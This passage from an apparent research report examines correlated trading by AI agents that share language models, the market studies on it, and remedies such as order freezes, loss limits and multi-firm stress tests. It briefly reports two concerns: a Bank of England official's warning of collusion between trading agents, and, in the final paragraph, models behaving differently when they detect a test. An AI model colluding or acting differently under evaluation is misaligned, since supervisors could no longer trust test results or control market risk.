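Shi and Hollifield (2025), in *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation*, had earlier found that isolated agents could become as similar as communicating ones. They ran 450 simulations, each with five agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using prices from January 2024 to September 2025. Every month, each agent saw its previous formula and its results, then wrote a formula for dividing its money among ten stocks. Some groups held discussions or saw rankings, while others had no contact.

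In technology stocks, the average correlation between isolated agents' allocations rose from 0.185 in the first month to 0.870 in the last. Among agents that discussed their strategies competitively, it ended at 0.859. By the effective-number formula, five isolated agents were equivalent to 2.9 independent ones in the first month and 1.1 in the last.

The agents used the same model throughout, so sharing a model cannot by itself explain the increase. Shi and Hollifield attribute it to the market, where all agents had the same data and mathematical functions, and those whose formulas earned more received more capital. They did not vary these features one at a time, so their explanation is untested. It is still plausible, because the Q-learning investors in the simulated fund also came to act alike by learning from similar results.

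This may help explain why isolated DeepSeek and Grok agents overlapped much less than most of their communicating counterparts. The isolated agents got little feedback in seven trading days, and they might have become more alike over a longer period. If so, communication may mainly make agents converge sooner.

### How many accounts agents run

Brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents trade with real money. Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to agents on 27 May 2026 and lets customers choose which one to connect. According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among other platforms with related services, but does not report how many agent accounts they have.

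These accounts are probably too small to have much effect on the market as a whole. Robinhood reported assets of $383 billion for 28.9 million funded customers at the end of October, or about $13,000 each. If 70,000 agent accounts held that much on average, they would hold about $0.9 billion in total. They could still move the price of a thinly traded stock if many of them bought it. The figures do not show which models the agents use or how often they trade, and they exclude agents run by investment firms.

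### Trading while ChatGPT is down

Far more investors ask a chatbot for advice and then place their own trades than let an AI trade for them. Researchers usually cannot see who seeks this advice, but they can study what happens when a popular chatbot has an outage unrelated to the stock market.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The study compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. It identifies small investors' trades by the fractions of a cent in their prices.

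| | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices (effective spread) | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one firm | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during outages. Within industries, the strongest common movement explained 14.1% of the variation in returns, against 20.8% at the comparison times. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors' beliefs more alike, which turns their separate mistakes into a risk for the whole market.

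The most direct measure of herding gives this conclusion little support. If ChatGPT led investors to trade in the same direction, their orders should have become less one-sided during outages, but the study found no significant change. The balance between buying and selling did fluctuate more, which could mean investors had less in common but could also have other causes.

The fall in market-wide volatility also seems too large to result from a 5.6% fall in small investors' trading. All stocks share the same market movements, so the estimate depends on only 21 outages, however many stocks the study includes. Unusual comparison days can therefore distort it. The outage of 20 March 2023 makes up nearly a tenth of the outage time, and its comparison days fall in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were unusually volatile. This would make the outage look calm by comparison.

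Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, also found lower trading volume and less volatile returns during ChatGPT outages, but they interpret this as a loss of informed trading. Volume fell more for companies with recent news and for those owned by institutions that trade often. They also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. Their university, SMU, describes the result as evidence that professional investors use ChatGPT and that it makes the market more efficient.

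Price changes should last if the investors causing them have good information, and fade if those investors are overreacting. Xiaoxue He found that prices tended to recover within days of heavy selling by small investors, and that this pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages. But the differences between outages and normal times were significant only at the 10% level, so they are weak evidence that ChatGPT causes overreaction.

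An outage also cannot isolate the effect of investors sharing a model, because it removes ChatGPT's help with research along with any similarity among its answers. Trading volume would probably also fall if investors used a hundred unrelated chatbots and all of them failed at once.

### Bots that keep trading

Blockchains show automated trading more clearly because they publicly record every trade and every new piece of trading software. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) matched AI outages with about five million trades on the Ethereum blockchain by bots, such as those that exploit price differences between exchanges. On the day of an eight-hour outage of AI coding services, about a third fewer operators released new trading software. Releases recovered within days, and existing bots' trading did not detectably change.

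These bots therefore seem to depend on AI when people write them but not when they trade. Wu notes that a bot has to act within milliseconds, while a request to a large language model can take several seconds. A model outage would not stop all such bots at once. They could still share a flaw if their operators used the same model to write the code, but Wu did not test whether they traded alike.

### What investors ask and what they hold

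Investors who use the same chatbot do not seem to all get the same advice. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied investors' conversations with an AI service. Differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers' characteristics, perhaps because people asked different questions. But the overall tone of the answers about a stock was correlated with its unusual price movements on the same day.

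This correlation does not show that the answers moved the price. Fan Wu, a co-author of the study, told CUHK Business School that generative AI echoes existing market sentiment and does not independently influence trading. He added that users who trust the answers may also act on them and push the price up. The service and its users could both be responding to the same news, with the answers adding to the effect.

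Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. According to Xiaoxue He's summary of a study by Even-Tov and colleagues, the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. The correlation is probably between the stocks within each portfolio, which would mean ChatGPT had helped people diversify. That finding would not show whether different investors held the same stocks, and diversification can make portfolios more alike.

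### AI adoption and herding indices

Researchers also look for herding in share prices. If investors buy or sell everything together, returns on individual stocks should stay unusually close to the market's return when the market moves sharply. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, Sabkha and Jbir applied this idea to the shares of major US financial firms from 2010 to 2025. They measured AI adoption from the text of the firms' annual reports.

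AI adoption did not increase herding on average, but greater adoption across the sector was associated with stronger herding when markets fell, particularly after 2017. Greater adoption was also associated with lower financial stress in general.

The link to trading by AI is weak. The index measures how much banks and other financial firms discuss AI in their reports, while the herding measure depends on everyone who trades their shares. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud could raise the index without affecting how anyone trades. AI adoption also grew alongside many other changes in markets. Most of the period came before chatbots were widely available. Returns can also bunch together because bad news affects all banks, even if investors ignore one another.

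None of these market studies shows that a common model caused similar trades, because none has data on which model influenced each order. A broker with agent accounts could make a better test possible by recording the model behind each order and the agent's instructions and holdings. When a provider replaced a model, researchers could then check whether the agents using it changed their trades in the same way, while similar agents on other models did not.

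## Official assessments and proposed remedies

Financial supervisors usually know far more about what a firm owns and owes than about which AI model its traders consult. They therefore base their warnings about crowded investments on actual positions, but warn about AI traders mostly in terms of what could happen.

### What supervisors know about AI traders

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it listed market correlations as one of four main ways AI could increase systemic risk, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyber attacks, and models or data that firms cannot properly check. Firms may use the same models because they copy one another, because a model improves as more people use it, or because few models are good enough.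 They may also share training data without knowing it, since providers do not always disclose their sources.

According to the FSB, language models are likely to have a minimal effect on market correlations if firms mainly use them to draft documents, train staff and look up information, but the effect could be significant if firms use them to devise investment strategies and manage risk. AI could also make trading more varied by helping firms build customised strategies. In 2024, most uses of AI in finance were for internal operations and compliance, but the evidence for this was thin. National authorities had only irregular snapshots of narrow groups of firms, and they knew even less about firms they did not supervise.

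In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar account in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, as evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. Even research may cause harm, because if analysts at ten firms ask the same model to assess the same company, their traders may reach the same view even though a human places every order.

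Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, but she gave no example from a real market. The Bank's later warnings were also about possible harm. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined in November how markets might react when many agents respond to similar information. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall also raised the possibility of collusion between agents.

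The Bank of England has been more concrete about investors' shared bets on AI companies. In its July report, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), it said that high concentration, leverage, and correlated positions that follow price trends might amplify a fall in share prices. This is the familiar danger of overlapping portfolios, and it would exist even if humans made every trade.

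### Surveys and guidance

Surveys give a rough idea of how quickly AI is spreading in finance. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported adopting AI agents. Of all respondents, 29% were running pilots and 23% had gone further. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. These figures don't show how many firms let agents trade.

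There is even less information about how many trading agents rely on the same provider. Wang and Saxena found that 12 of the 15 published academic designs for trading agents they reviewed used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The most widely used design, TradingAgents, now runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by default, so developers who copy its code will share a model unless they change the setting. Wang and Saxena also cite Robinhood's report of more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, over twice the early July figure. But the number of accounts does not show which models they use, and academic designs may differ from the systems inside trading firms.

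In June 2026, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. These cover governance, the development and use of AI systems, and risks from cyber attacks and suppliers. They are not an international standard, and the FSB did not write them to address recent risks from frontier models. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version, published in October, has stronger advice on agents, including that firms should supervise higher-risk uses more closely and set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of the risks but objected to turning the practices into prescriptive rules.

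A firm could follow this advice and still contribute to a crash. Suppose 400 firms each run one agent and require human approval for orders above $50,000. Each agent then sells 300 shares at $100, as in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. Each order is worth $30,000, so none needs approval, but together they total $12 million. A lower threshold would catch them, and delays of different lengths might spread out the sales, but Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a human for every action an agent takes.

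### Project Logos

Central banks have begun to study AI traders. On 4 June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of rule-based managers, and observe how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time.

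The BIS's outline of the project also includes identifying what drives correlated behaviour, examining whether stress and uncertainty amplify it, and testing interventions. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. The BIS project page, last updated on the day of the launch, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results.

The comparison with fixed rules will depend on which rules the researchers choose. If the language models' allocations have a correlation of 0.4, for example, they will look varied next to those of ten managers all following one formula, but alike if the ten managers follow unrelated formulas. To find out why the models are alike, the researchers would also need to include a no-peer baseline and vary the model, the prompt and the information separately. Findings about portfolio allocation may also be of little use for understanding crashes that last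 only minutes.

### Which remedies have been tested

Most of the evidence on remedies for AI traders comes from simulations, and some proposals have no test behind them yet.

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Limits on exposure to one borrower | In use |
| Different AI suppliers | Tested on exam-style questions and in simulated markets |
| Market-wide trading pauses | In use, and tested with simulated AI traders |
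| Order freezes and loss limits outside the model | Required for some conventional trading, and tested with simulated AI traders |
| A second source for news | Tested with simulated AI traders |
| Varied prompts and private information | Tested in simulations, with mixed results |
| Human approval of risky actions | Recommended, but untested against a joint sale |
| Public-policy goals in agents' instructions | Proposed |
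| Disclosure of shared holdings and models | Partly in use for holdings, proposed for models |
| Joint stress tests | In use for human decision-makers, in development for AI agents |

### Exposure limits and different suppliers

A limit on loans to any one borrower can stop a single default from ruining the lender. It would not have protected Bank B in the original example, which lost money when the price of a shared bond fell.

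A limit on each bank's share of a bond issue would only partly contain the losses that spread through falling prices. Suppose the limit is 5% and, as in the Mexican study, selling a given percentage of an issue lowers its price by the same percentage. One bank's failure could then lower the price by at most 5%. But ten banks at the limit own half the issue, and if they all follow the same risk rule, they may sell at the same time and lower the price by 50%.

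Requiring firms to use different AI suppliers helps only if those suppliers' models make different mistakes. In Kohli's tests, errors were almost as correlated across model families as within them. If trades were as correlated as those errors, 100 agents using models from one family would be equivalent to 2.2 independent agents, and 100 using models from different families would be equivalent to 2.5. A regulator would therefore learn more by measuring how similarly the models behave than by counting suppliers.

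Supplier diversity is a better defence against outages. The faulty CrowdStrike update, for example, crashed only computers that ran the company's software. Breeden asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems. But two AI suppliers could still fail together if they rent computing power from the same cloud company, and the FSB notes that a few companies dominate the cloud market.

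Diversity can also mean using worse models. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, the benefit of more accurate models outweighed the loss of diversity. A rule that pushed some firms towards a clearly weaker model would protect against a rare joint failure but cause extra mistakes every day. Switching may also require a firm to rebuild systems designed around one model.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

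Whether a trading halt prevents a crash depends on what triggers the halt and how fast the price falls. US exchanges apply a pause called Limit Up-Limit Down to large stocks. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds.

Suppose a share falls suddenly from $100 to $92. The average is still $100, so the lower limit of $95 blocks the fall. If the share instead loses $2 a minute for four minutes, the average drops to $96.80 and the lower limit to $91.96, so the price falls by 8% without reaching the limit. The simulated agents' sales after the false headline also arrived over about four minutes, and the pause did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

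Wang and Saxena compared the pause with three controls built into the agents' trading systems. An order freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The freeze and the hard limits work without waiting for the language model. The table shows the average maximum fall in price with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model.

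| | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked in all three cases because it responded to the first sharp fall, before most of the orders arrived. With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still ended in a crash, because agents sold on the news before they had lost anything. Together, the freeze and the hard limits prevented every crash that the agents would otherwise have caused and kept the agents from deepening the 2010-sized one.

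The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what happens when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the position after a 3% loss instead of halting the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past the threshold, and their sales pushed still more past it. A rule that protects one investor can therefore cause a crash when hundreds follow it, much like the capital rules in models of fire sales.

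Checking a second source prevented the crash triggered by the headline but could not help when agents were reacting to prices. It can also fail if the second outlet copies the first. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in at least 80% of headline runs. Checking who published a story may not be enough either, because the real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came through channels such as a hacked news account and a press-release service.

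### The costs of stopping trade

A sensitive freeze will sometimes stop trading for no good reason. In an hour without a shock, it halted trading among 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and among 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced this to 0.2 and 1.5. The freeze did not trap investors when bad news was true. When the asset's value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, while with the freeze and hard limits the price ended within 0.1% of it.

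These results depend on other traders being willing to buy during the freeze. The freeze applied only to the AI agents, and the simulation's value traders always had enough money to buy a cheap asset. In a market where AI agents were also the main buyers, freezing them all could leave sellers without buyers. The FSB warns that firms could deepen a crisis by using their "kill switches" at the same time. Market makers may have similarly worsened quantitative funds' losses in August 2007 by withdrawing from the market.

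A halt can also bring sales forward. If traders expect the market to close after a 5% fall, those who need cash have a reason to sell when it has fallen by 4%. Wang and Saxena's simulation could not capture this, because its agents sold with fixed probabilities, however close a halt was. An unpredictable trigger might reduce the incentive to sell early, but it would also make planning harder for firms.

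When the problem is a lack of buyers, a central bank can buy the asset itself. The Bank of England's gilt purchases in 2022 are evidence from a real crisis that this can work. But investors may borrow more if they expect a rescue.

Conventional trading already uses some of the controls that Wang and Saxena tested. US rules require brokers with market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. None of the 15 academic designs describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. Many are research prototypes, though, and a broker's own limits would still apply to any orders they sent. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their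 failures.

### Making agents less alike

Varying the agents' prompts can raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but it may introduce new dangers, as the trend followers did in Wang and Saxena's market. Splitting each sale into four equal orders prevented the headline crash with 200 agents but not with 400.

Private information can also make orders less alike. Suppose each agent's order is a weighted average of a shared news report and its own research. The two are equally variable and unrelated. With equal weights, the correlation between two agents' orders is 0.5, so a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent agents. If the shared report's weight is one quarter, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the maximum rises to ten.

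Firms' research may not be independent if it comes from the same model. Private signals can even make investors act more alike, as they did in Anand and colleagues' simulated fund. Even if a regulator encourages firms to do their own research, it cannot easily require them to reach different conclusions.

Breeden suggests exploring whether agents' objectives could include public-policy goals. An agent might, for example, be told to avoid selling into a falling market. This could help if every agent followed the instruction, but each firm would do better if its own agent sold first while the others waited. In Fu and colleagues' simulated bank, the depositors' promises to stay worked partly because they were binding. An instruction to avoid selling could also conflict with a firm's duty to its clients.

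### Disclosure of shared holdings and models

Disclosure can show a supervisor where portfolios overlap before anyone has to sell. The Mexican data made this possible for banks, but did not cover pension funds or other investors holding the same securities. In 2022, British insurers held similar assets to the LDI funds but sold almost no gilts, so a supervisor also needs to know how much each holder has borrowed and what would force it to sell.

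Nobody has an equivalent record for AI models. A useful one would list each agent's model and version, its main sources of information and the value of the assets it controls. The supplier's name alone would not reveal that models from different companies had similar training data. Reporting such details confidentially would help supervisors choose which models to test, but a company could object that its instructions and data are trade secrets.

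Public disclosure could also change the trading it describes. Some investors might avoid an asset if they knew it was crowded, as several agents did in Fayaz and colleagues' experiment. Others might treat a list of popular holdings as a recommendation. If the list also showed who would soon have to sell, traders could sell first and buy back at a lower price, making the forced sale more costly. Aggregate figures published after a delay would reduce this danger but be less useful during a crisis.

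### Stress tests with several firms

A stress test of one firm can miss the effect of other firms' reactions. Suppose Banks A and B have their original balance sheets again, each with equity of 10, and a test lowers the price of their common bond by 5%. Each loses 2 and passes with equity of 8. But each must then sell 18 of bonds to return to its leverage target, and their combined sale of 36 lowers the price by another 10%. Each loses 2 more on the bonds it keeps, which leaves equity of 6 even if it sold the rest at the price before this second fall. Testing the banks together reveals this second loss.

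The Bank of England has already run multi-round stress simulations in which market participants learned of one another's actions and could respond. Breeden says AI makes such work more important. A supervisor could use AI agents to repeat the same crisis hundreds of times, change one model or prompt, and compare the results. Firms would have to supply the instructions and tools their agents use, because testing only the underlying models could miss similarities created by shared prompts or data.

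Past crises make poor test cases for language models because the models may recognise them, as Gemini probably did with the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. A supervisor who tested Gemini only on the original tweet would have concluded that it resisted hoaxes well. Tests therefore need events that the models have not seen. Even then, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, as Breeden notes some models have done. Supervisors would also need to compare the results with the agents' actual trades and repeat the test whenever a provider updates its model.
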